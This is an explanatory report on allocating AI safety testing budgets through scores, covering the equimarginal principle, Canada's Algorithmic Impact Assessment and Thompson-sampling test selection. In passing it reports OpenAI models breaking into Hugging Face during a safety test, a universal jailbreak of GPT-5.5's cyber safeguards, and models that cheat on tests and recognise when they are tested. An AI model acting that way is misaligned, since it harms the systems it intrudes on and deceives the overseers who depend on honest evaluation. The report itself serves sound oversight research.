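# Can a single score divide AI safety testing budgets and compute among projects?

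## The allocation problem and what a single score must do

AI safety testing examines what an AI system can do, what it tends to do and whether its safeguards hold, preferably before public release. Developers test their own systems, and government institutes and independent organisations test them too. None of them has the money, staff, computing power or access to test everything worth testing, so they have to choose. One way to choose is to give every candidate project a score and divide the budget according to the scores. Whether this can work depends on what the score would have to measure.

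### The shortage in 2026

In July 2026, several testers described their working conditions for Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Some had days instead of weeks to study a new model before its release. Many shared a single access point with other testers, and its cap on requests stopped them before they could finish a large test. Benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule) that are hard enough to probe a strong model's hacking skills also use more and more compute, meaning processor time. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, had a request for a benchmark built on serious, unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, he would have to buy such flaws on the exploit market, where each one costs $50,000 to $100,000 and the Russian and North Korean governments bid against him.

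Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warned in January that limited access, information and time can make external evaluations less rigorous and their results less certain. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* later reported that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, had agreed with OpenAI on five business days with the Astra model but got four. Outside evaluators commonly get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

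Investigations after an incident face the same limits. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that the three outside researchers who investigated had six days on site. They had so much material that they gave a large part of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated well below that of human researchers.

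### What a testing budget is divided among

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. Researchers usually give the system questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. A trial is one run of a system on one task or scenario. Evaluators repeat trials because a system's answers vary from run to run. In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), OpenAI says that outsiders' evaluations provide additional evidence for claims about a model's critical capabilities and safeguards.

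The testing budget is whatever limits this work, whether money, compute, staff hours or days of access. For example, SecureBio had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026 for its assessment. In that week, the team ran four question-and-answer benchmarks, a test of which requests the model refuses, and two sets of tasks in which the model had to plan and use software tools, mostly with ten or more trials per task. Three biologists also spent a total of about 22 hours in open-ended conversation with the model. The team did not systematically check how well the safeguards would withstand jailbreaking, which uses prompts designed to make a model ignore them. This omission is understandable, because in a one-week assessment, hours spent on one test are not available for another.

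Budgets get divided like this at several levels. Somebody decides which systems to test. For each system, somebody divides the effort among biology, hacking and the risk that the system escapes its operators' control. Within each risk area, somebody chooses the scenarios and the number of trials for each. Testing also competes with research into better tests. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, invited proposals for such research in 2025 and expected grants of $200,000 to $5 million. A grant at the bottom of that range would buy two to four of the software flaws that Canal was pricing.

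In this report, a project is anything that competes for the budget at one of these levels, and an allocation score is a number that sets how much each project gets. A score that works at one level may not work at another, because deciding how many more trials of a scenario to run is very different from deciding whether to fund a research team.

### The rule an ideal score would follow

Suppose a tester has a fixed budget and wants to avert as much loss as possible. Write Vᵢ(xᵢ) for the loss averted by xᵢ hours of testing on project i, and cᵢ for the cost of an hour. The marginal value of the project is what the next hour would add, the slope Vᵢ′(xᵢ), as opposed to what all the hours together have achieved. If the next dollar would add more at project A than the last dollar is adding at project B, then moving a dollar from B to A raises the total. The tester can go on making such moves until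 none of them helps. At that point

V_A′(x_A) / c_A = V_B′(x_B) / c_B

and the same holds for every other project that receives anything. A project whose very first hour is worth less than this common level gets nothing. Economists call this the equimarginal principle. It holds when returns diminish, i.e. when each further hour on a project adds less than the one before.

Suppose two projects share a budget of 100 testing hours, and an hour costs the same on either. Testing a project for x hours averts a loss of L(1 − e^(−kx)). Here L is the expected loss if nobody tests, which is the probability of each harm multiplied by its size, summed over the harms. The constant k is the speed of testing, with each hour removing about a share k of the remaining loss. Project A has L = 100 and k = 0.002, so halving its expected loss takes about 347 hours. Project B has L = 40 and k = 0.05, so halving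 its expected loss takes about 14 hours.

The slope of the curve is Lk·e^(−kx). It starts at 0.2 for A and at 2 for B, so the first hours should all go to B. B's slope falls to 0.2 after ln(10)/0.05, or about 46 hours. The two projects then share the remaining hours, keeping their slopes equal. Setting 0.2e^(−0.002x) equal to 2e^(−0.05(100 − x)) gives x = (5 − ln 10)/0.052, which is about 52 hours for A and leaves 48 for B. Together they avert a loss of 46.2.

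The table compares that split with simpler policies, and adds a smaller and a larger budget.

| Policy | Averted with 40 hours | Averted with 100 hours | Averted with 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to A, the larger loss | 7.7 | 18.1 | 86.5 |
| All to B, the higher starting marginal value | 34.6 | 39.7 | 40.0 |
| Half to each | 29.2 | 46.2 | 103.2 |
| Equal marginal value | 34.6 (A 0, B 40) | 46.2 (A 52, B 48) | 123.4 (A 917, B 83) |

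With 100 hours, giving everything to B averts more than twice as much as giving everything to A. With 1,000 hours, giving everything to A averts more than twice as much as giving everything to B. So no fixed ranking of A and B is right for both budgets. Even at 100 hours, when B is the better project, giving it all the hours loses about a seventh of the achievable benefit. To divide a budget, a score must either come with a curve that describes how a project's value falls as hours go into it or be recomputed as testing proceeds.

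The table also shows that at 100 hours an even split, which needs no score, matches the optimum to one decimal place. That is a coincidence of these numbers, and at 1,000 hours the even split averts about a sixth less than the rule would. Still, a score has to beat simple rules of thumb by enough to justify computing it, and sometimes it won't.

### What the rule takes for granted

The example works because it stipulates L and k, whereas a real tester has to find their values. Each of the following assumptions can fail separately.

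A score needs a measurable outcome, but nobody observes the loss that a test averted, so every real score uses a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the outcome that matters. Open Philanthropy's criterion for a good proxy is construct validity, meaning that high scores on the test should go with high performance in the real world and low scores with low performance, though the foundation says this is often difficult to assess. The US standards agency NIST also distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and the two can differ, as Jamison (2026) reported in *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*. In November Anthropic researchers argued that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves in real use, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech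 companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation nonprofit METR, told Axios that models cheat on tests more than they used to and are learning to recognise when they are being tested. If he is right, test scores become a worse proxy as systems become more capable and testers need them more.

A single score must be comparable across projects, meaning that equal scores on two projects must stand for equal amounts of the thing that matters. Benchmark scores lack this property even when one organisation tests one model. In SecureBio's tests, GPT-5.5 got 52.0% on practical virology and 53.2% on rare expert knowledge in biology. The first score was the highest SecureBio had seen from any model on that test, while the second was lower than those of three earlier OpenAI models, once SecureBio had set aside the questions those models refused. An international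 network of government testing institutes completed its first guidance on best practice in July 2026, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) expects agreement of that kind to make evaluations easier to compare. Such agreement should help in comparing virology scores from two laboratories, but it does not establish how many points on a virology test are equivalent to a point on a hacking test.

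The tester must know what more testing would achieve. In the example this is k, and it matters as much as L does. Open Philanthropy's list of open research questions included the marginal returns to methods that draw more performance out of a finished model, such as better prompts and tools, so in 2025 a major funder of evaluation did not think anyone had the curves. What AISI has measured since suggests that they differ a lot in shape, to go by The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*: on a medical benchmark every model levelled off within the standard compute budget, whereas no model solved one long hacking task with fewer than 30 million tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads and writes. On a task like the second, the first stretch of spending returns nothing and a later stretch returns a great deal. A tester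 who follows the slope would give up too early. (There is also a benefit that the example leaves out, the value of information, which is how much a test improves the decision it informs.)

Scoring projects separately and adding up the scores works only if the projects are independent, and they often aren't. A jailbreak that testers find while probing for hacking may also work on questions about pathogens, in which case time spent on one project reduces the loss that remains in the other. Costs interact too. When several testers share a capped access point, each trial that one of them runs leaves fewer for the others. The summed scores will therefore count some benefits twice and miss some costs.

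Testing prevents harm only if somebody fixes the flaws it finds. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described to NPR a cycle of testing, fixes and more testing before a developer decides on release, and time pressure tends to cut that cycle short. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards after six hours of expert red teaming (deliberate attempts to break the safeguards). OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final configuration. In a milder case, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that the model refused 66% of high-risk biological prompts after its limited release, against over 90% for the best models. The pre-release tests had run with the biological filters switched off, so this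 doesn't prove that OpenAI ignored a finding, but it does mean that a model can go through a thorough assessment and still reach its first customers with weak refusals.

If the developer fixed only one in ten of the flaws found in project B, each hour of testing there would bring a tenth of the benefit, and the best split of the 100 hours would move from 52 for A and 48 for B to about 96 and 4. Very few people who propose scores for testing have good data on fix rates.

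Finally, people must not be able to game the score. Amin Karbasi, chief AI scientist at Cisco, told Axios that if every model gets 95% on a benchmark, the companies may be training on it. SecureBio guards against this by keeping some tasks entirely private and checking whether models do worse on them than on tasks others have seen. It also gives developers only summary statistics, so that they can't optimise for particular tasks. These measures are sensible, but they protect only test results. The other inputs, the size of the loss and the likely progress per hour, usually come from people with a stake in the answer. A research team that knows its grant depends on L has a reason to find a large L.

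### For and against writing the score down

The best reason to use a score, even though six assumptions can fail, is that people who divide a budget put relative values on the projects anyway. When SecureBio gave 22 expert hours to conversation and made no systematic attempt at jailbreaking, that amounted to a judgement about where the next hour was worth more, whether or not anyone thought of it that way. An explicit score lets others check the judgement. It also treats the same inputs the same way, regardless of when a project is scored or who runs it. Disagreements become more useful too, because two testers who disagree about a 52/48 split can find out whether they differ about the size of the loss in A or about how fast testing would reduce it, and they can investigate the second.

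In 2026, the realistic alternative to a score is negotiation with the companies whose systems are under test, rather than calm expert deliberation, and that leaves allocation open to lobbying. Recent arrangements look negotiated. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says a team of six will work at OpenAI for four months, while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a stay of six weeks. METR's assessment at OpenAI begins with a single training run, and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* notes that OpenAI acknowledges this is narrower than what METR had proposed. There may be good reasons for each of these figures, but nobody has published a common standard that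 an outsider could use to derive them.

Bargaining can also influence the findings. Companies let evaluators in voluntarily, so, as Chan told Axios, "you have to stay on their good side." Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the hope of future access can shape what an evaluator concludes now, and that the AEF-1 standard has no remedy for this. A published score would at least show when a company's favourite topic gets more hours than its score justifies. It could help an evaluator with four days divide them well, but it would not provide more time.

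The case against a single score is that it tends to underrate new kinds of risk. Imprecision alone doesn't count against it, since unaided judgement is imprecise too. L and k are easiest to estimate where tests already exist and the harm is familiar. A new kind of risk has neither advantage, and an empty cell in a spreadsheet tends to become a small number or a zero. The Hugging Face breach, for example, began in the safety tests themselves. A score that counted only the harm a model might do after its release would have rated the danger of those tests at zero. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, has since argued that release is no longer the important barrier and that a misaligned model would already do harm during training or internal tests. Testers who divide their time by feel might also have missed this danger, but they would not all have missed it for the same reason.

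With one score, one bad weight misdirects the whole budget. When several groups choose separately, they make different mistakes, and some of those cancel out. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an AI Evaluator Forum open letter signed by more than 100 people, calls on AI companies to bring in several evaluation organisations across a range of risk areas and to let them say publicly where their conclusions differ. A single score would merge those differences before anyone had seen them. It would also shift lobbying from the allocation to the weights, which fewer people read.

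Most of these objections apply to using a score alone to decide allocations. They have less force when testers publish the score and may overrule it with written reasons. But people can then lobby for overrides, and how much protection the score still offers against lobbying depends on who judges the reasons.

### What "objective" can mean here

The open letter calls for "scientific objectivity", which its signatories describe mostly in terms of conduct: evaluators keep editorial control, disclose conflicts of interest and take no payment that depends on their findings. An evaluator who meets these standards can still use a bad formula. A score can be objective in a different and narrower sense, if its calculation is reproducible. Anyone who divides 100 hours using the example's values of L and k will get 52 and 48.

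Suppose another tester thinks that the loss from project A is 1,000 rather than 100. Her calculation is just as reproducible, and it gives A about 96 of the hours. If she is right about the loss, the 52/48 split averts about a quarter less loss than hers. Testers could plausibly disagree by a factor of ten about the harm from a catastrophe that has never happened.

Some of that disagreement is about probability, and evidence could narrow it. The rest is about how bad one harm is compared with another, such as how many emptied bank accounts are as bad as one death, or whether harming a million people is a million times worse than harming one. Better statistics can put error bars on a model's accuracy, but more trials of either system would not show which of the two testers has the right weights.

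## A questionnaire score for government AI projects in Canada

Canada's federal government had to choose weights of this kind and put them in writing. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat writes management rules for federal departments, and its *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has bound them since April 2020. Before a department uses an automated system to make or support an administrative decision, it must fill in a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines an administrative decision as any decision that could affect legal rights, privileges or interests.

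The answers add up to a score, which places the project at one of four levels. The level determines how much outside review and human control the project needs. A project here is one automated system in one department. The score mostly allocates the time of people such as reviewers and senior officials, rather than compute.

### How answers become a level

The current questionnaire in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (May 2026 edition) has 65 risk questions, worth up to 169 points in total.

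| Area | Examples of what the questions cover | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, vulnerable clients, legal authority | 10 | 22 |
| System | Capabilities, who built it, who is accountable | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | Whether it can explain its outputs, whether it keeps learning | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | The kind of decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | Effects on rights, health, income and ecosystems; how long they last | 20 | 52 |
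| Data | Personal information, security class, measures against bias | 16 | 55 |

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, concern safeguards such as consultations, audit trails and a way for clients to challenge a decision. A project that earns at least 80% of these points, or 62 of the 77, has its risk score reduced by 15%. Scoring fewer than 62 leaves the risk score unchanged, and points beyond 62 reduce it no further.

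The result, as a percentage of the maximum risk score, determines the level. Level I (little or no impact) runs from 0 to 25%, Level II (moderate) from 26 to 50%, Level III (high) from 51 to 75% and Level IV (very high) from 76 to 100%. In points, Levels II, III and IV start at roughly 44, 86 and 128.

The next table shows the main duties at each level. The peer review duties come from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. The other rows follow the Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft of the amendments that the government made in June 2025.

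| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts and two independent reports |
| Final decision | The system may decide | The system may decide | A human must decide | A human must decide |
| Approval to operate | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |
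| Staff training | Basic | Basic | Technical and recurring | Technical and recurring |
| Testing and monitoring | Required | Required | Required | Required |

The last row matters most for dividing a testing budget. Before launch, every department must have processes for testing its data and model for unintended bias, and the 2024 draft adds testing for accuracy and possible infringements of human rights. After launch, departments must monitor outcomes on a schedule. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat lists testing and monitoring among the baseline duties that do not vary with the level. It suggests that departments might revisit the questionnaire more often for projects at Levels III and IV, and that they can align those reviews with their monitoring. The score determines how many outsiders check a department's work, but the rule does not tie a number of tests, a sample size or a sum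 of money to the score, so the department decides how much testing to do.

### A benefits project, from its answers to its duties

Employment Insurance is Canada's benefit for people who have lost their jobs. When new information about a claim arrives, an officer may have to recalculate the benefit, and about 300,000 of these tasks have arrived each year since 2013. Employment and Social Development Canada has a backlog of them on claims that have ended or gone dormant. Its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describes a machine-learning model that sorts this backlog by whether the benefit would rise, fall or stay the same. The department can then close the "no change" cases and send officers to the others first.

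The department's answers earned the project 30 risk points:

| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Without the system, service would not be timely or efficient | 2 |
| The decision concerns social assistance | 1 |
| The system supports an officer instead of replacing one | 2 |
| The effects are reversible and brief | 2 |
| Little or no impact on rights, dignity and privacy, health, income or ecosystems (five questions) | 5 |
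| The system uses personal information in decisions about the same people | 6 |
| The data come from several sources, and the system connects to other IT systems | 8 |
| Security class of the data, who controls them and who collected them | 4 |

The department answered no to questions about vulnerable clients, high stakes, public scrutiny and the use of discretion, and each answer added zero to the score.

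This assessment used an earlier version of the form, which had a maximum of 126 risk points and 46 safeguard points, according to an older edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The project earned 29 safeguard points, or 63% of the maximum, which was too few for the discount. Its score therefore stayed at 30 out of 126, or 23.8%, which is Level I.

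Under the rules of the time, Level I required no peer review, client notice, special training or extra approval. The department still had to publish a general explanation of the system and meet the baseline duties to test and monitor it. It also planned, on its own initiative, random manual checks of claims that the model had marked "no change".

### What a common form achieves

The argument for the form is that every department answers the same questions and takes on more duties as the stakes rise. This narrows disagreements to particular answers, where otherwise the benefits and immigration departments would each decide for themselves what counts as risky. Departments must also publish the results, so an outsider can redo the sum above and object to a particular line.

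Because the levels are wide, a change in score can also leave a project's duties unchanged. For example, Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* covers an AI assistant that helps staff work through a backlog of federal pay cases. The project had 54 risk points. It earned 37 of 46 safeguard points, just enough for the discount, which lowered its risk score to 46. Both scores fall in Level II (43% and 37%), so losing the eight-point discount would not have changed the project's duties. If most projects sit well inside a level, the exact weights matter little.

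The questionnaire score works if departments only need to sort projects into a few groups. It gives testers much less information than they need to apply the rule of equal marginal value, because the questionnaire doesn't estimate what another week of review would find. Two projects that score 60% require the same review, even if one is a simple system that an expert could check in a day and the other has many undiscovered faults.

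### Who supplies the answers

The department that wants the system also scores it. In the benefits case, the respondent was a senior economic analyst in the branch responsible for the programme. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat recommends a team with several kinds of expertise, but the team still belongs to the department. There is a practical reason for this, since few outsiders know where the data come from or what the system connects to, but it means that the people who choose the answers also have to meet the extra requirements that come with a high score.

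The tool's instructions bias the score further downward. A team that doesn't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. Not knowing about a risk therefore counts the same as having evidence that the risk is low, and a team that investigates its system thoroughly can end up with a higher score than one that doesn't. I see no good reason for this rule in a tool meant to direct scrutiny, because uncertainty is often a good reason to run a test.

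Peer review exists partly to catch wrong answers. Reviewers have to check the responses against the documents and confirm the level, and if they find discrepancies they should stop until the department has dealt with them. The department chooses the reviewers and may pay them, although the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat treats payment as a possible conflict of interest that the department must manage. The bigger gap is that Level I projects get no peer review, so a team whose answers are too low can end up with a score that removes the review that would have caught them. Checking a random sample of Level I forms would address this with little effort.

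Teams could also easily game the score. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, the online version of the questionnaire, is open source, and its instructions allow teams to use it as many times as they need. This helps teams see early which duties they will face, but it also lets a less honest team try different answers until the level drops. Neither of the two published assessments shows any sign of such gaming.

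### Adding up unlike harms

The tool's designers weighted each question by their own judgement of the risk it introduces, not from a record of harms, and they consulted public institutions, academics and civil society groups. Totals are comparable across projects only if a point from any question represents the same amount of risk. That seems unlikely given the pay assessment, where a connection to other IT systems added four points, as did the use of judgement or discretion, but moving from "little to no impact" on health and well-being to "moderate impact" added one.

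That one point is also odd because it counts a benefit as risk. Public Services and Procurement Canada chose "moderate" because it expected the assistant to spare staff repetitive work and reduce their stress.

Adding points also limits how much any one kind of harm can affect the result. Suppose a project gets the maximum on the current form for both decision and impact, and no points elsewhere. It scores 60 out of 169, or 36%, which is Level II. The system could then make final decisions without a human, despite having the worst possible answers about harm. A real project like that would get some points elsewhere, but it would need about 26 more, from questions on topics such as data sources and system design, to reach Level III.

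The benefits assessment's score doesn't account for the model's accuracy or the number of people affected, both of which are needed to calculate an expected loss. Employment and Social Development Canada reports in an unscored text box that its model correctly identifies "no change" claims 90% of the time, and that the worst case is a claimant who deserves a higher benefit and doesn't get it. No scored question covered the number of people affected, so the same answers would give 30 points to a system with a hundred cases and to one with 300,000.

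### Three points below the line

The benefits project scored 30 points, three short of the 33 where Level II began. The department answered no to the question of whether clients in this line of business are particularly vulnerable, which added no points. On the same version of the form, Public Services and Procurement Canada answered yes for its pay project, whose clients are pay staff and public servants with pay problems, and that answer added three points.

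If the benefits department had answered yes, its project would have scored 33 points, or 26.2%, which is Level II. It would have needed at least one outside expert, a published review and a notice to clients. Both answers are defensible. The benefits model handles old claims, and the pay project exists because of serious failures in Phoenix, a federal pay system. Still, many people would find it strange that claimants of unemployment benefits count as less vulnerable than government employees, and whether the benefits project needs outside review depends on that judgement.

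The safeguard discount creates a second cutoff like this. On the current form, a project with 49 risk points and 61 safeguard points scores 29%, which is Level II. One more safeguard point lowers its score to 24.6%, which is Level I, and it no longer needs peer review. Yet a project at 26% and another at 75% both need a review by one expert. Any system of levels has cutoffs, but if the amount of review rose gradually with the score, a small error in the score would change the amount of review only slightly.

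### Compliance and revisions

Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cited a Globe and Mail report that departments had so far submitted only one assessment, which came from the Treasury Board itself. It also relayed two criticisms, that a questionnaire may be a weak evaluation tool and that the impact score leaves room for interpretation. The Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* has later assessments, including one from 2022 for a system that sorts visa applications and the pay assessment, which it released in April 2024.

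Participants in consultations on the Directive asked for a public register of automated systems, stronger oversight and better assessments, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's summary, *Phase 1 of Stakeholder Engagement on the 3rd Review of the DADM*. They also wanted the government to examine whether the existing requirements work. The officials in charge call the tool a work in progress, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*.

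The government has since responded to some of this. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* says that the June 2025 amendments strengthened senior officials' accountability and improved testing and monitoring, and that the questionnaire gained more detailed questions about systems, algorithms and impacts. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat had proposed that a senior official approve each assessment, and that departments send the secretariat a summary of how they comply before they launch a system. Its draft also had departments record complaints, unexpected impacts and cases in which staff overrule the system, and use these records to correct problems. The questionnaire's weights lack evidence on whether projects with high scores tend to do more harm, and such records could provide it over time.

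None of this tests whether different departments would give the same project the same level. Researchers could check by giving one project file to teams in several departments and comparing the levels they assign, but nobody seems to have published such an experiment. Until somebody does, the only support for the claim that one form makes departments comparable is the wording of its questions.

The revision also changed the weights. The maximum score rose from 0 to 17 for questions about the system and from 6 to 15 for questions about the algorithm, but fell from 27 to 22 for questions about the project area. A score of 30 on the new form therefore does not measure the same thing as a score of 30 on the old one.

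### How weights decide a ranking

The weights in Canada's questionnaire are fixed until the next revision. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) lets readers change one of its weights and see how the ranking changes.

 Their dashboard covers 18 AI models and 19 public benchmarks, which they group under the four risks that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI prioritises. It combines a safety score s, for how well a model behaves on the benchmarks, with a capability score c from a separate index:

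score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

A higher result means a safer model. The weight w runs from 0, where only behaviour counts, to 1, where only lack of capability counts. The formula includes capability on the reasoning that the same bad behaviour is more dangerous in a more capable model.

In an invented example, model A has s = 90 and c = 60, and model B has s = 70 and c = 20. A behaves better and is much more capable.

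| Weight w | Model A | Model B | Safer by this score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 70 | A |
| 0.25 | 73.5 | 72.4 | A |
| 0.5 | 60 | 75 | B |
| 1 | 40 | 80 | B |

The order of the two models flips at a weight of about 0.27. With the same test results, a tester who examines the less safe model first would start with B below that weight and with A above it. More trials can't determine w, which expresses how much good behaviour should make up for extra capability. At w = 0.5, a 1% higher safety score makes up for a 1% fall in 100 − c. At w = 0.25, a safety score a third of a percent higher makes up for the same fall.

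The form of the equation is also a choice. Someone who thinks of risk as bad behaviour multiplied by capability could multiply each model's shortfall in safety by its capability. That gives 10 × 60 for A and 30 × 20 for B, so the two models tie at 600.

The dashboard's real results contain a similar case. Its overall company scores match a plain average of the four risk scores, which puts xAI at 59.6 and the Chinese developer Z.ai at 59.3. xAI does better on cyber offence (71.2 against 61.1), while Z.ai does better on loss of control (65.0 against 60.2). Counting loss of control twice would put Z.ai ahead by 60.4 to 59.7, whereas counting cyber offence twice would widen xAI's lead to more than two points.

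Emmerson and colleagues also let readers switch from average to worst-case results, which use each test item's lowest score across several rewordings and simulated situations. Switching lowers scores by 14 to 37 points, depending on the model, and can change the order again. Testers may prefer the average if they are interested in ordinary use, but have reason to prefer the worst case if they are worried about rare failures.

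Readers may not understand these choices even when they are shown openly. In a survey of 21 volunteers who had explored the dashboard, 20 said they understood what the score represents, but only 10 said they understood what it does not represent. The sample was small, and because the answers were self-reported, actual understanding may have been lower.

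## Choosing test runs by failure rate and harm

Canada's questionnaire gives each project one score before the system goes into use, and the score stays the same until somebody fills in the form again. In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) propose a score that testers recalculate after every trial, so each result influences which test they run next. In their method, a project is a test scenario and the budget is a number of trials.

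The scenarios are conversations with an airline's customer-service agent. Most come from the benchmark *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024). A language model plays the customer, and the AI agent under test has to look up records and change bookings while following the airline's rules. A program then compares the final database with the one a correct agent would have left.

### Impact times failure rate

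The score of a scenario is

score = impact × estimated failure rate

Impact is a number for how bad a failure would be. A fixed rule assigns it before the first trial, using the wording of the task and its list of correct actions:

| Impact | What the scenario calls for |
|---|---|
| 5 | An irreversible action |
| 4 | A change to the records that involves a payment or needs the customer's confirmation |
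| 3 | Any other change to the records |
| 1 | Only looking something up |

Test results never change the impact, but the failure rate is unknown at the start, and testers have to estimate it from the same trials they are trying to allocate. Always running the scenario with the highest current score can go wrong early. Suppose a cancellation scenario fails half the time but happens to pass its first trial. Its observed failure rate is now zero, so its score is zero too, and a tester who follows the scores won't go back to it while any other scenario scores above zero.

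### Thompson sampling, one trial at a time

Thompson sampling avoids this problem by accounting for the uncertainty in each estimate. For each scenario, the tester keeps a probability distribution over the possible failure rates instead of a single estimate. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury use beta distributions, which have two parameters, a and b, and a mean of a/(a + b). As Agrawal and Goyal explain in *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (2011), Beta(1, 1) is a natural starting point because it treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After each test, the tester adds one to a for a failure or one to b for a pass.

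The tester picks the first scenario at random. Every later trial has four steps:

1. Draw one random failure rate from each scenario's distribution.
2. Multiply each draw by the scenario's impact.
3. Run the scenario with the highest product.
4. Update that scenario's distribution with the result.

Here is one round with three invented scenarios.

| Scenario | Impact | Failures and passes so far | Distribution | Mean | Random draw | Impact × draw |
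|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel a booking | 5 | 1 and 3 | Beta(2, 4) | 0.33 | 0.55 | 2.75 |
| Change a flight for a fee | 4 | 3 and 1 | Beta(4, 2) | 0.67 | 0.45 | 1.80 |
| Look up a baggage allowance | 1 | 4 and 0 | Beta(5, 1) | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

If the tester went by the means, the flight change would come first, at 2.67 to the cancellation's 1.67. But the cancellation got a high draw in this round, so the tester runs it. A failure would change its distribution to Beta(3, 4) and raise its mean to 0.43, while a pass would change the distribution to Beta(2, 5) and lower the mean to 0.29.

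With few trials the distribution is wide and high draws are common, so the method still picks scenarios that have passed once or twice. As passes accumulate, the distribution narrows towards zero and the method rarely picks the scenario. In a three-option example from Russo and colleagues' *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017), the method picks one option about 82% of the time, another about 18% and the third almost never. A tester who always picked the option with the best current estimate would pick the first every time.

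### What the contextual version adds

This procedure starts with no information about an untried scenario, whereas the contextual version estimates its failure rate from similar scenarios. The contextual version describes each scenario by 17 features, such as whether the task involves a payment, how many passengers there are and how ambiguous the request is. After every trial, it refits a logistic regression (a standard model for predicting yes-or-no outcomes) to all the results so far and uses it to predict the failure rate of every scenario.

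The prediction counts as two imaginary trials. If the model predicts a failure rate of 0.8 for an untried scenario, the distribution becomes Beta(2.6, 1.4), with a mean of 0.65 instead of 0.5. If two of ten real trials then end in failure, the mean falls to 0.33, compared with 0.25 without the prediction. The prediction now raises the mean by 0.08 instead of 0.15, and its effect shrinks further as more real trials are run.

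### What 50 trials found

Maji and Ghose Chowdhury collected 824 trials of 70 scenarios, 50 from the benchmark and 20 of their own, with between 6 and 17 trials each. OpenAI's GPT-4o played both the agent and the customer. They then tested each allocation rule by replaying these trials. Each time a rule picked a scenario, it received the next result from a shuffled list of that scenario's recorded trials, and the scenario became unavailable once its list ran out. They tested every rule on the same 30 shuffles.

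Each failure earns points equal to its scenario's impact. The table shows each rule's points as a percentage of those earned by an oracle, an imaginary tester who knows all the results in advance and picks the most valuable ones.

| Rule | 50 trials | 100 trials | 300 trials | 700 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform: take the scenarios in turn | 24.9 | 26.4 | 37.0 | 81.2 |
| Highest observed failure rate | 66.5 | 76.0 | 70.4 | 99.9 |
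| Simple risk-aware: highest impact × observed failure rate | 82.1 | 81.3 | 82.5 | 99.9 |
| Thompson sampling without context | 81.8 | 77.7 | 90.3 | 99.7 |
| Thompson sampling with context | 86.1 | 79.7 | 90.1 | 99.7 |

The two middle rules follow the current figures nine times out of ten and otherwise pick at random. They also treat an untried scenario as certain to fail, so they try it early.

With 50 trials, Thompson sampling with context earned 215.4 points on average, about three and a half times the 62.2 earned by uniform testing. The paper's cost figures imply that it found about 44 failures with an average impact of 4.9, while uniform testing found about 22 with an average impact of 2.9. The higher average impact is partly built in, because Maji and Ghose Chowdhury judge the rules by the same impact numbers that their method uses to choose scenarios. The rule that ignores impact found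 about 42 failures, nearly as many as Thompson sampling with context.

Most of the gain is available without Thompson sampling. The simple risk-aware rule was ten points behind at 50 trials, the equivalent of two irreversible failures, and slightly but not statistically significantly ahead at 100. Thompson sampling was clearly better at 300 and 500 trials, where the version without context did just as well as the one with it. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury attribute this advantage to Thompson sampling exploring less as evidence builds up, while the simple rule keeps making 10% of its picks at random. The simple rule's vulnerability to an unlucky first pass probably contributes too.

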